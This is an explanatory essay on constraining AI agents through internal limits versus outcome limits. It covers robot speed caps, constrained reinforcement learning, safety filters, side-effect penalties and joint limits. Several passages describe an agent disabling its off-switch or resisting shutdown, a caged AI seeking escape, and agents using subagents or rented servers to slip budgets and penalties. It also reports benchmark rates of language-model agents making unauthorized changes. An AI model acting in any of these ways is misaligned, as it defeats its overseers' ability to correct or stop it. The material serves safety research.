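# Constraining an agent's own internal state rather than its effects on the world

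## What it means to limit the agent instead of the world

A constraint on an artificial agent is a limit that holds while the agent pursues its task. The agent may be a robot, a program that acts on a user's behalf, or a neural network that answers questions. An internal constraint limits a variable that belongs to the agent itself, such as its speed, spending or code, while an outcome constraint limits what happens in the world outside the agent.

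A robot that carries boxes through a warehouse might have two rules, "never move faster than 0.25 m/s" and "never injure anyone". The speed rule is an internal constraint, and the injury rule is an outcome constraint. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, gives 0.25 m/s as the maximum speed for an industrial robot while a worker teaches it its motions by hand, because a person can still avoid a dangerous contact at that speed. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the international standard for industrial robots, requires a reduced-speed function with the same limit, according to the machine-safety consultancy IBF Solutions.

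Engineers chose the speed limit to prevent injuries. Speed is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. A heavy robot can obey the limit and still injure someone, for example by pinning a hand against a shelf at 0.25 m/s, and it can break the limit without injuring anyone if it moves at 2 m/s in a locked, empty hall.

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) sorts safety limits by what they protect. It lists limits on temperature, contact force and battery level under the safety of the system itself, and lists obstacle avoidance and limits on the speed of the tool at the end of a robot arm under the safety of the system's environment. If limits are sorted by the variable they constrain instead, a cap on the tool's speed is an internal constraint regardless of what the cap protects, because the speed belongs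 to the robot. Contact force is harder to classify, since it arises only when the arm touches something and its size depends on both the arm and the object.

### The agent's part and the world's part of the state

Write the state of the whole scene at step t as sₜ = (xₜ, wₜ). The agent's part x holds the robot's joint angles, speed, battery charge and memory. The world's part w holds the shelves, the boxes and the people. If the robot takes action aₜ, the two parts change roughly as follows:

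xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ) + εₜ

wₜ₊₁ = F(wₜ, xₜ, aₜ, uₜ)

Here ε is the disturbance that the world adds to the robot's own variables, and u is what people and other machines do in the meantime. An internal constraint has the form g(x) ≤ 0; for the speed rule, g(x) = v − 0.25. An outcome constraint has the form h(w) ≤ 0, where h might be the number of injuries.

When ε is small, the robot's own dynamics are enough to predict whether it will keep the speed rule. Suppose it moves at 0.20 m/s, updates its command every 0.1 seconds, and the floor never adds more than 0.01 m/s within one update. Any acceleration up to (0.25 − 0.01 − 0.20) / 0.1 = 0.4 m/s² keeps it within the 0.25 m/s limit, and the calculation doesn't require any information about shelves or people. The prediction is no longer reliable if ε exceeds its bound, as it might on a ramp with a heavy load or when a forklift bumps the robot from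 behind.

The injury rule requires a model of F and some idea of u: where people stand, how they walk, whether a box would slide off in a hard stop. It also requires a model of the human body. OSHA refers to permissible forces and pressures that differ by body region and depend on whether the body part can move away or is trapped between the robot and something fixed. The robot also has less evidence about its surroundings than about itself. Its joint sensors report its own posture, but Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a camera image can show an object's shape and leave its mass, friction and contact state uncertain.

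A worked example from a warehouse puts both parts of the state into one inequality. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review by the founder of the firm STATE16, computes the distance a mobile robot needs in order to stop:

stopping distance = vτ + v²/(2b) + m

where τ is the delay between sensing and braking, b the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.95 m. If something blocks its view and it can vouch for only 0.8 m of clear floor, it should not go. At 0.25 m/s the same formula gives about 0.28 m, and the robot may proceed. The stopping distance depends almost entirely on x. The clear floor belongs to w, and there lies the danger: with an out-of-date map the robot may count on space that a pallet now occupies, pass its own check and hit the pallet.

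One way to handle uncertainty about the state is to permit an action only if the constraint holds for every state in an uncertainty set around the estimate. For a rule on the robot's own state x alone, that set only has to cover the error of the robot's own sensors, but for a rule on the world state w, it has to cover what the robot cannot see.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The field models the task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step and a budget. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman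 and state the problem as:

maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected reward r while keeping the expected cost c within a limit d. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count less. Many learning methods solve this problem by having the agent maximize r − λc, where the multiplier λ rises while the expected cost is above d and falls while it is below d.

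The cost c is a function of the whole state s, so it can depend on x, w or both, and the solution method is the same in every case. The benchmark *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tests seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated tasks. In one task, a humanoid incurs a fixed cost at every step on which it exceeds a speed limit. In others, a moving body incurs a cost whenever it touches a solid obstacle. Both kinds of cost go into the same sum, and a policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode stays below 25.

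This neutrality has a drawback during training. On the humanoid speed task, Tomilin and colleagues tracked four of the methods. All four ended within the budget, but three exceeded it during training, one of them by more than the whole budget on average. The agents had to discover the speed limit by breaking it, just as they would have to discover obstacles by hitting them. A governor on the motors could have enforced the limit from the first step. Speed is also easier to measure outside the simulator, which measures speed and contact with equal precision. In a real warehouse, a wheel sensor measures speed, but no comparable instrument measures injury.

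### On average or at every step

A budget on expected cost permits violations. If each step of speeding costs 1, a budget of 25 allows 25 speeding steps in every run, or 250 in one run out of ten and none in the rest. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven ways of writing a safety constraint. Four of them, written without discounting, show how the formulations differ.

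| Form of the limit | Formula | What the robot may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ c] ≤ d | Speed for a long time in some runs, if other runs balance it |
| Chance of any violation | P(unsafe at some step) ≤ δ | Speed freely in a fraction δ of runs |
| Total cost in every run | P(Σ c ≤ d) = 1 | Speed a little in each run |
| Cost at every step | P(c ≤ ξ) = 1 at each step | Nothing above the threshold ξ, ever |

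The first two rows are related because the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. A designer who holds the expected number to 0.01 therefore also holds the chance of any violation to at most 1%. A budget of 25 gives no such guarantee, because a probability can never exceed 1 anyway. Tomilin and colleagues evaluated safety only in the first form, which they describe as the most widely adopted in the field.

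Both internal and outcome constraints can apply either on average or at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues list a cap on a robot's motor torque next to a minimum distance between cars, and both must hold at every step because a single excess of torque can ruin the hardware and even one collision is unacceptable. The torque cap is easier to guarantee. It requires a good model of the motor, while the distance between cars also requires a bound on what other drivers will do. Similarly, no designer can guarantee with probability 1 that a robot will avoid collisions if a person might step out from behind a shelf within its stopping distance.

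### Where a limit takes hold

Designers can enforce a constraint in the agent's goals or training, in a separate layer that blocks or corrects its actions, or in the hardware.

Training puts the limit in the learned policy, so the agent complies only as well as it has learned to. The simplest method subtracts the cost from the reward. Tomilin and colleagues found that this kept the agent within budget in 50% of their task settings, compared with 96% for a method that adjusts the weight on cost, λ, as it learns and 12% for an agent that ignored costs. The method that reached 96% earned lower rewards, and "within budget" still refers to average cost.

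A separate layer acts while the agent runs. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) defines a safety filter as a fallback policy that keeps the system in a safe set, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and a scheme that overrides the action when the monitor flags it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes three designs that people often confuse. Suppose the box robot's planner commands 0.6 m/s. A shield rejects the command or substitutes another, such as a stop. A safety filter in the narrow sense changes the command as little as possible, here to 0.25 m/s. Runtime assurance hands control to a trusted backup controller when the robot leaves its permitted operating range. Kushwaha and colleagues report that limits that must hold at every step usually rely on outside mechanisms like these.

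*Towards Safe World Models* warns that even when the filter is a separate layer from the planner, both can fail from the same cause if they share a corrupted camera stream or map. This is a bigger problem for outcome constraints, because a filter for collisions needs information about the agent's surroundings and often gets it from the planner's cameras. A filter for speed can instead rely on a wheel sensor that the planner doesn't use.

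Hardware can enforce a limit regardless of what the software does. OSHA describes a "limiting device" that stops all robot motion at the edge of a permitted space, independently of the control program. It also describes robots that are safe by design because they can carry very little or move only slowly. A gearbox that cannot turn the wheels faster than 0.25 m/s enforces the speed rule directly. But no gearbox responds to injury as such, so to put the injury rule into hardware, engineers have to replace it with something mechanical, such as a weaker motor, padding on the corners, or a fence that keeps people out.

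Limits on actions lie between internal constraints and outcome constraints. An action is the agent's own output, so a layer can inspect it before it takes effect, but its meaning depends on the environment that receives it. The limits that Or writes as c(a, s) ≤ 0 include payload limits, collision constraints, restricted zones and mission rules. The less of w a limit involves, the closer it is to an internal constraint. "Never send a delete command" is a condition on the text of the command. "Never delete a file that somebody needs" covers the same action but is very nearly an outcome constraint.

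### Where the agent ends

The split into x and w assumes that someone has already decided what belongs to the agent. The standard textbook rule is awkward for the robot. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, places anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily outside the agent, so motors, linkages and sensors belong to the environment, as do a person's muscles and skeleton. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge". The robot's controller can set a voltage but has to wait for the wheels to respond, so under this rule the robot's speed is part of the environment and the speed limit is an outcome constraint.

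Sutton and Barto hold that where to draw the line between agent and environment depends on the purpose. A driver's actions, for example, may be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tires, or choices of where to drive. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) considers a step that processes observations before the learner uses them, which can be counted as part of the agent or part of the environment. The theoretically optimal values generally differ between the two descriptions, but once the form of the learned function is fixed, many learning algorithms behave identically under both.

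For an internal constraint the choice does matter, because it determines what the constraint limits. Suppose a software agent may use ten hours of processor time, and it rents a server. If x covers only the agent's own process, the agent can stay within its ten hours while the server runs for a thousand. A similar problem arises when memory is limited and the agent keeps a notes file. The file counts as part of the agent under the control rule, because the agent can rewrite it at will, but it sits on a disk that other people can read and edit. A hired helper, whether a person or a subagent (a separate system that the agent builds or instructs), counts as outside the agent under the same rule because it makes its own choices, even though it does the agent's work.

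There is no settled theory of where an agent ends and its environment begins. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this boundary among the questions that the field struggles to study in a general way, because it has no standard mathematical model of an agent. The same list includes the extended mind, the philosophical idea that a notebook can be part of a person's thinking. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the line between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding, so a list of variables drawn up at design time may go out of date. The practical remedy is to write the boundary into the rule. A limit on "all processor time billed to this account" covers the rented server, though not a machine that somebody lends for free. A constraint on outcomes largely avoids the problem, since an injury counts whether the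 robot or its helper caused it, but the injury then has to be traced back to the agent.

The boundary between agent and world is also imperfect. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an idealized agent that interacts with the world only by receiving sensory information and sending motor commands. Real agents can be affected in other ways: one can drop an anvil on its own head, or eat a mushroom that changes how it thinks. A technician who edits the robot's speed setting also bypasses the boundary. In the equations above, ε is then no longer small, and the robot's own dynamics no longer predict whether it will keep its limit.

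### Directing, limiting and opposing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment, drew a related distinction in Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, with far more capable systems in mind. Directing an AI means getting it to want to do the right thing in some domain and to understand that domain well enough to do it. Limiting an AI means designing it so that it doesn't think or act in domains where this hasn't been achieved. Opposing an AI means stopping it from doing harm it would otherwise do.

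The entry's example is an Internet connection. A directed AI uses the connection for good ends. A limited AI that suddenly receives one does not use it, because its programmers have not yet approved that domain. An opposed AI runs on a machine with no network cable, inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals in case it tries to transmit by manipulating its memory chips. The limited and the opposed AI both stay offline, but only the opposed AI might be searching for a way out.

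Yudkowsky's advice is never to build a computation that looks for ways to hurt people and then try to stop it from succeeding. Opposing the AI is a fallback for when other measures fail, such as a lever that cuts power to the whole computing center. Directing what an AI wants is much more demanding than limiting what it thinks about. For example, a limited AI does not think about its shutdown button, while a directed AI has to want the button to exist and want the button's state to follow the operators' decisions. The directed AI must also have no wish to influence those decisions, and no wish for anything beyond an orderly shutdown to follow.

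An internal constraint can either limit an agent or oppose it. A planner that considers only speeds up to 0.25 m/s is limited, while one that is rewarded more for faster deliveries but is repeatedly slowed by a governor is mildly opposed. The difference hardly matters for the box robot, which cannot tamper with the governor, but it matters for an agent that can write code, hire help or edit its own settings. Limitation also has a weakness, because something has to recognize which domain a line of thought belongs to, and that is much harder than measuring a speed.

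### Three questions to ask of a constraint

A limit on the robot's speed is easier to check than a limit on injury. Speed is a metered variable, which an instrument reads by counting or direct measurement. Someone has to infer injury, an interpreted variable, through a model of what the signals mean, and two competent observers may disagree about a bruise.

An agent can follow the letter of such a rule and still defeat its purpose, even without bad intent. For example, a learning robot that isn't allowed to drive faster can still deliver more boxes by stacking them higher, and a taller stack topples more easily.

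What does it leave uncovered? When a box slides off the parked robot onto someone's foot, the robot's speed is zero.

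## Constraints on outcomes and what they require

An outcome constraint can cover the box that slides off a parked robot, because it applies to the injury rather than the robot's speed. To write one, a designer has to say which outcomes are bad, either by listing them or by penalizing side effects in general. A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require. For example, a robot crossing a room might break a vase that it could have gone around.

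### Lists of forbidden and permitted changes

A list of forbidden outcomes covers only what its author thought of, and an agent that pursues an incomplete objective may sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, compare this difficulty to the frame problem, the old AI problem of stating everything that an action does not change. Designers usually respond by amending the reward each time the agent does something unwanted, which is slow and doesn't address effects that nobody has foreseen or noticed.

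A designer can also list the permitted changes and treat every other change as a violation. The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this idea to language-model agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets. If W is the set of changes the agent made and A is the set the user authorized, plus a few bookkeeping changes, then

collateral damage = W \ A

which is everything in W that is not in A. A program extracts W from the log of the agent's tool calls, so the check needs no human or model as a judge. Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage. If the agent also comments on the linked internal ticket, the comment is a violation, however helpful it may be. For an ambiguous request A is empty, and the agent should ask a question before it changes anything.

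Eleven models, since overtaken by newer ones, each attempted 201 tasks and made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although every model reached the goal in at least 85% of its runs. Among runs that reached the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. Ambiguous requests inflate that figure because they have no goal condition and automatically count as reaching the goal. On the 156 clear requests, the share was 4.1%.

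What counts as A depends partly on policy. If only changes visible outside the organization count, the overall rate falls by half, to 7.6%. Three annotators reached a clear majority on 78 of the changes they reviewed and agreed with the program on 72. A policy of asking for confirmation cut violations by 52–71% in three models, but those models completed 13 to 17 percentage points fewer tasks.

All of this depends on software that records each change as a separate entry with a named target. In a warehouse, by contrast, nobody could write down every permitted position of every pallet. The method also limits the agent's actions more than their consequences, so an authorized email can still do harm.

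Some guards for language-model agents rely on general properties of an action instead of a list for each task. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two such guards. Progent grants each tool call the least privilege it needs, and POLAR blocks calls whose actions are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a provider mark a tool as read-only or destructive, though the marks are only advisory. Research on general side-effect penalties also began with reversibility.

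### Penalizing side effects in general

A general penalty needs a baseline, meaning the course of events against which the agent's effects are measured, and a way to measure how far the world has moved from it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate these two choices. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

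where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation between them and β is the weight of the penalty.

They prefer a penalty to a hard constraint because some tasks require irreversible changes. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can't make an omelette, however large the reward, because it can't unbreak the eggs. A penalty lets the agent break eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but still deters it from walking through a vase to save a few seconds.

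### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works well if the agent is the only source of change, but otherwise it gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner, who eats it. This outcome deviates from the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

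The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is not penalized for it. This baseline causes a problem when the task is to prevent something. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it over the edge. In the baseline the vase is broken, so an intact vase is a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. The agent therefore does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

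*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, the default is an intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. But a delayed effect can escape the penalty. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling at the next step, so doing nothing then also leads to a broken vase. To catch such effects, the agent has to simulate and compare two futures, one after its action and one after doing nothing.

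Even with simulation, the stepwise baseline can leave an agent with no reason to prevent damage from its earlier actions. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent pays the penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the open door and the broken vase are the default, so it gains nothing by closing the door. The ordinary inaction baseline gives it a reason to close the door, because in that baseline the agent never opened it.

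Krakovna said on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that she had first concluded that the stepwise baseline was clearly better, but this example led her to favor something closer to the ordinary inaction baseline. The vase on the belt could then be handled through the reward function, which should give reward for every state in which the vase is intact, not just for the moment of rescue. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans regard offsetting as unsolved. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, they object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. Many tasks also have no distinct finished state, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to resist being switched off.

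Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so spilling coffee on the seats would not count as a side effect when measured against that baseline. A better default would be to follow the road, but then somebody has to define a safe default for each kind of task.

Krakovna and colleagues formally defined interference in 2020. A side-effect term creates an incentive to interfere if any policy scores better than the baseline policy on that term alone, with the task reward removed. They proved that their method, which starts the baseline policy at the beginning of the episode, creates no such incentive in deterministic environments. The problem is harder when the environment involves chance. If a diner walks in with 10% probability, the agent should leave the sushi alone when the diner comes and should not destroy it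 when nobody comes. The agent can't determine which case it is in from an average over the two.

### Relative reachability

The next choice is the measure of deviation. An obvious candidate is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 1, this is the probability of ever reaching y. The unreachability measure is then 1 − R(s; s′). Its weakness is that it reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one.

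Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Here S is the set of all states. Each state y that is harder to reach from the current state than from the baseline adds to the penalty, and states that are easier to reach add nothing.

For a worked example, take a room with two rows and four columns. The robot can push the box but can't pull it.

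| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Bottom row | robot | box | goal | empty corner |

The robot can reach the goal by moving two steps right, but this pushes the box into the corner, where it stays permanently. Going around through the top row takes four steps and leaves the box in place. The robot can't get below the box, so the box never leaves the bottom row. The box therefore has 4 possible positions and the robot has 7 for each of them, which makes 28 states.

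From the starting state, the robot can reach all 28 states. With the box in the corner, it can reach only the 7 with the box there, so with γ = 1 the deviation is (28 − 7)/28 = 0.75. After the detour it can still reach all 28, so the deviation is zero. If the goal gives a reward of 50 and each step a reward of −1, as in a similar environment used by Krakovna and colleagues, pushing the box gives a total reward of 48 − 0.75β and the detour gives 46. The robot therefore takes the detour if β is greater than about 2.7. Because nothing in the room moves by itself, all three baselines give the same answer.

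In the published version, the box blocks the only way through, so the agent has to push it. It can push the box down into a corner, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right, where it remains movable. The agent can't restore the starting state in either case, so unreachability gives both moves the maximum penalty. Relative reachability gives the corner move a larger penalty because it makes more states unreachable.

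The method in the 2020 paper is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do other tasks in the same place later. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, but only those that would also have been achievable under the baseline. In deterministic environments, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

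### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces the reachability of states with the ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. For each auxiliary reward function i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total discounted reward it could collect on that goal if it took action a now and then acted as well as possible. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing, the no-op:

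PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The scaling makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets its weight.

Return to the small room at the moment when the robot has pushed the box once, so that the robot stands in column 2 and the box in column 3. A second push would put the box in the corner. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 on arrival, so that Q is γ raised to the number of steps. With γ = 0.996, the values are:

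| Auxiliary goal | Q if the robot waits | Q if it pushes | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box in the left corner | 0.972 | 0 | 0.972 |
| Robot in the top right cell | 0.984 | 0.988 | 0.004 |
| Box in the right corner | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The penalty is 0.980, the scale is 2.948, and their ratio is 0.33. An ordinary step in this room has a ratio of about 0.004. With λ = 0.67, the pushing route loses about 0.23 in penalties and the detour about 0.01, so the detour scores higher if the goal is worth 1. The result depends on γ. With γ = 0.9, the ratios add up to 0.44 for pushing and 0.43 for the detour, so the penalty barely distinguishes them. Turner and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their crate environment, where a low γ led to a large penalty for movement itself and values near 0.996 worked best.

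Two of the three changes in the table are improvements, but AUP penalizes them too, to discourage the agent from resisting shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that its operators will switch it off unless it disables the switch. It could achieve almost every auxiliary goal better if it stayed on, so a penalty on decreases alone would not deter it from disabling the switch.

### What the experiments found

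In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues compared baselines and measures in small gridworlds, scoring the intended behavior as 1 and the unwanted behavior as 0. In the box environment, the relative reachability and attainable utility measures scored close to 1 with every baseline, while unreachability and an agent with no penalty scored 0. In the sushi environment, relative reachability and attainable utility fell to 0 with the starting-state baseline because the agent took the dish away. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 there, so a penalty with a poorly chosen baseline did worse than no penalty.

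Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds and varied AUP one design choice at a time. "Yes" means the best outcome in that environment.

| Method | Crate stays out of corner | Person unharmed | Off-switch left alone | Rescued vase stays safe | Passing pallet left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without simulation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
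| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, decreases only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The off-switch example shows why simulation matters. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is still on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting one step is worth 249 because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, although staying on is worth about 250 more than being shut down. An agent that simulates several steps of inaction compares disabling the switch with being shut down, so it incurs the full penalty.

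Relative reachability failed two of the five tests when it used an inaction baseline and penalized only decreases. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five with their own baseline and a penalty on absolute changes, so the table does not show that auxiliary goals are better than reachable states. More surprisingly, the auxiliary goals could be random. The standard setting used 30 random reward functions, and as few as five were enough. This suggests that an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

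In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) extended AUP to SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move and die. With a single random auxiliary reward function, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with modest overhead. SafeLife is much harder than a room with one crate, but it is still a grid, and Krakovna said on AXRP that basic tests in more realistic settings, such as a robot crossing a furnished room, had yet to be done.

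The way the weight was chosen makes these results look better than an operator could expect in practice. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight, β, separately for each environment, using a performance score that reflected the designer's true preferences. An operator in a new environment has no such score. The usual advice is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing damage.

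### Effects measured through the agent's own abilities

AUP is a hybrid of an internal constraint and an outcome constraint. It is meant to limit effects on the world, but it does so by limiting changes in what the agent itself can achieve. In the notation of the previous section, Qᵢ depends on both the agent's part of the state, x, and the world's part, w. If the robot fits itself with a larger battery, many Q-values rise and so does the penalty, though the warehouse hardly changes. If it locks a door to which it holds the key, the penalty is small because its own abilities barely change, even though everyone else loses access to the room.

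Turner and colleagues measure the agent's abilities because they picture a designer who gives an agent a reward function, sees a mistake and corrects the function. The correction helps only if the same agent can still do well under the corrected function, and a smashed machine or a disabled off-switch prevents that. In this setting, the agent's own ability is close to what the designer cares about.

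The agent's own ability is a weaker proxy for what other people can do. Reachability has the same limitation, because it counts the states the agent can bring about. *Be Considerate* (2021) likewise notes that the future-task reward depends on the agent's "own ability to complete possible future tasks". A subagent can also undo such penalties, because its abilities don't count as the agent's.

### Whether any action can have no effect

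Suppose a machine must make a sandwich without affecting anything outside a certain volume of space. Read literally, this rule forbids everything, including doing nothing. If the machine makes the sandwich, it affects anyone who sees it, and if it makes nothing, it affects anyone who sees that. In either case, the machine's mass exerts a gravitational pull on its surroundings.

An inaction baseline answers part of this objection, because the pull of a machine standing still is also present in the baseline and cancels out. Chaotic processes remain a problem, because even a small movement can change the weather months later. Lindner and colleagues point out that every action then looks like a large deviation. If λ is high, the agent does nothing, but lowering it may leave the penalty too weak to prevent real damage. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting distant consequences.

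One reply, suggested by Krakovna, is to describe the world as coarsely as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. Such a description might record whether a vase is intact but not the positions of air molecules. Lindner and colleagues answer that even a coarse description would include the weather, and that a capable system may develop finer descriptions on its own.

Lindner and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to compare probabilities instead of single histories. The penalty would compare p(s | A), the probability of state s given the agent's actions, with p(s | B), its probability under the baseline. Disturbances from elsewhere average out of both, so a storm that was equally likely either way would add little to the penalty. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working implementation.

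Krakovna notes that if the penalty leaves out unpredictable effects, an agent could deliberately achieve its goals through long chains of small causes, because the penalty would not cover them.

### Whether the measure can be neutral about values

Much of the appeal of these penalties is that nobody has to tell the agent what people value. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thinks a measure cannot easily be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. Krakovna said on AXRP that she "pretty much" agreed that a useful value-neutral measure is impossible.

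Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where an AI system chooses among several reactions and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste, while another produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen, so the penalty favors the toxic reaction. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low value still favors the toxic reaction. A penalty that treats good and bad effects alike also discourages unexpected benefits, such as a cheap way to capture carbon dioxide. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already treated side effects as a proxy for harm to others: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

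Defenders of neutrality can point to the random auxiliary goals. If real disasters destroy the ability to achieve almost anything, a measure can detect them without information about which goals people hold. But if people had valued human superiority at Go above nearly everything else, a program that beat the champions would have been a disaster, and few neutral measures would have counted it as a large effect. Defenders can answer that human goals are rarely of this kind, and that people can usually recover from a harm that leaves their options open. This is plausible for broken equipment but less convincing for suffering, which matters even if it leaves every option intact.

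Krakovna thinks neutrality isn't essential. A penalty is useful if it is easier to specify than everything people value, and if people can inspect it separately from the rest of the reward. Human preferences could enter through the description of the world or the weights on auxiliary goals. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* expresses more doubt that impact measures will solve alignment, but proposes also using a theory of impact to check that the part of a model that does the optimizing isn't biased toward particular values. Inspectors could then concentrate on the part that contains the model's objective.

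Weighting auxiliary goals could solve the chemical plant problem, since a goal such as "keep the river fit for fish" would penalize toxic waste. But someone would have to choose goals and weights that cover every state the plant might reach, and Lindner and colleagues note that this choice is open to the same kind of misspecification the penalty was supposed to guard against.

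## Limits on a robot's own position, speed and force

Each joint of a robot arm can turn only so far before it hits a mechanical stop or strains a cable. The simplest internal constraint is a cap on the joint's current angle, q ≤ q_max, where a sensor on the joint measures q directly. But a controller that only compares q with q_max will eventually break the limit, because a moving joint cannot stop instantly.

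### The viable speed

Suppose a joint is 0.1 rad (about 6 degrees) from its limit, and its motor can slow it by at most a_max = 5 rad/s². Braking from speed v takes v/a_max seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the joint turns through v²/(2·a_max) before it stops. From 1 rad/s, it needs 0.1 rad to stop and comes to rest exactly at the limit. From 2 rad/s, it needs 0.4 rad, so even at maximum braking it reaches the limit after about 0.05 seconds, still turning at about 1.7 rad/s.

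The faster joint was within its limit when the controller checked it, but no later command could have kept it there. To stop in time, it must satisfy v²/(2·a_max) ≤ q_max − q, which gives a maximum speed for every angle:

v ≤ √(2·a_max·(q_max − q))

A state that meets this condition is viable, meaning the joint can stay within its limits at every later moment. The joint may move at up to 2 rad/s with 0.4 rad left and up to 1 rad/s with 0.1 rad left, and it must be at rest at the limit. The lower limit, q_min, gives a matching condition for movement in the other direction.

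The formula assumes that the motor always delivers its full braking. *Robust Satisfaction of Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration Control* (Zanolli and Del Prete, 2023) allows for a disturbance of up to w̄ that opposes the braking and represents sensor noise, communication delays and errors in the model of the arm. In the worst case the joint slows at only a_max − w̄, so this difference replaces a_max under the square root. If w̄ is a third of a_max, the joint with 0.1 rad left may move at most at 0.82 rad/s instead of 1 rad/s.

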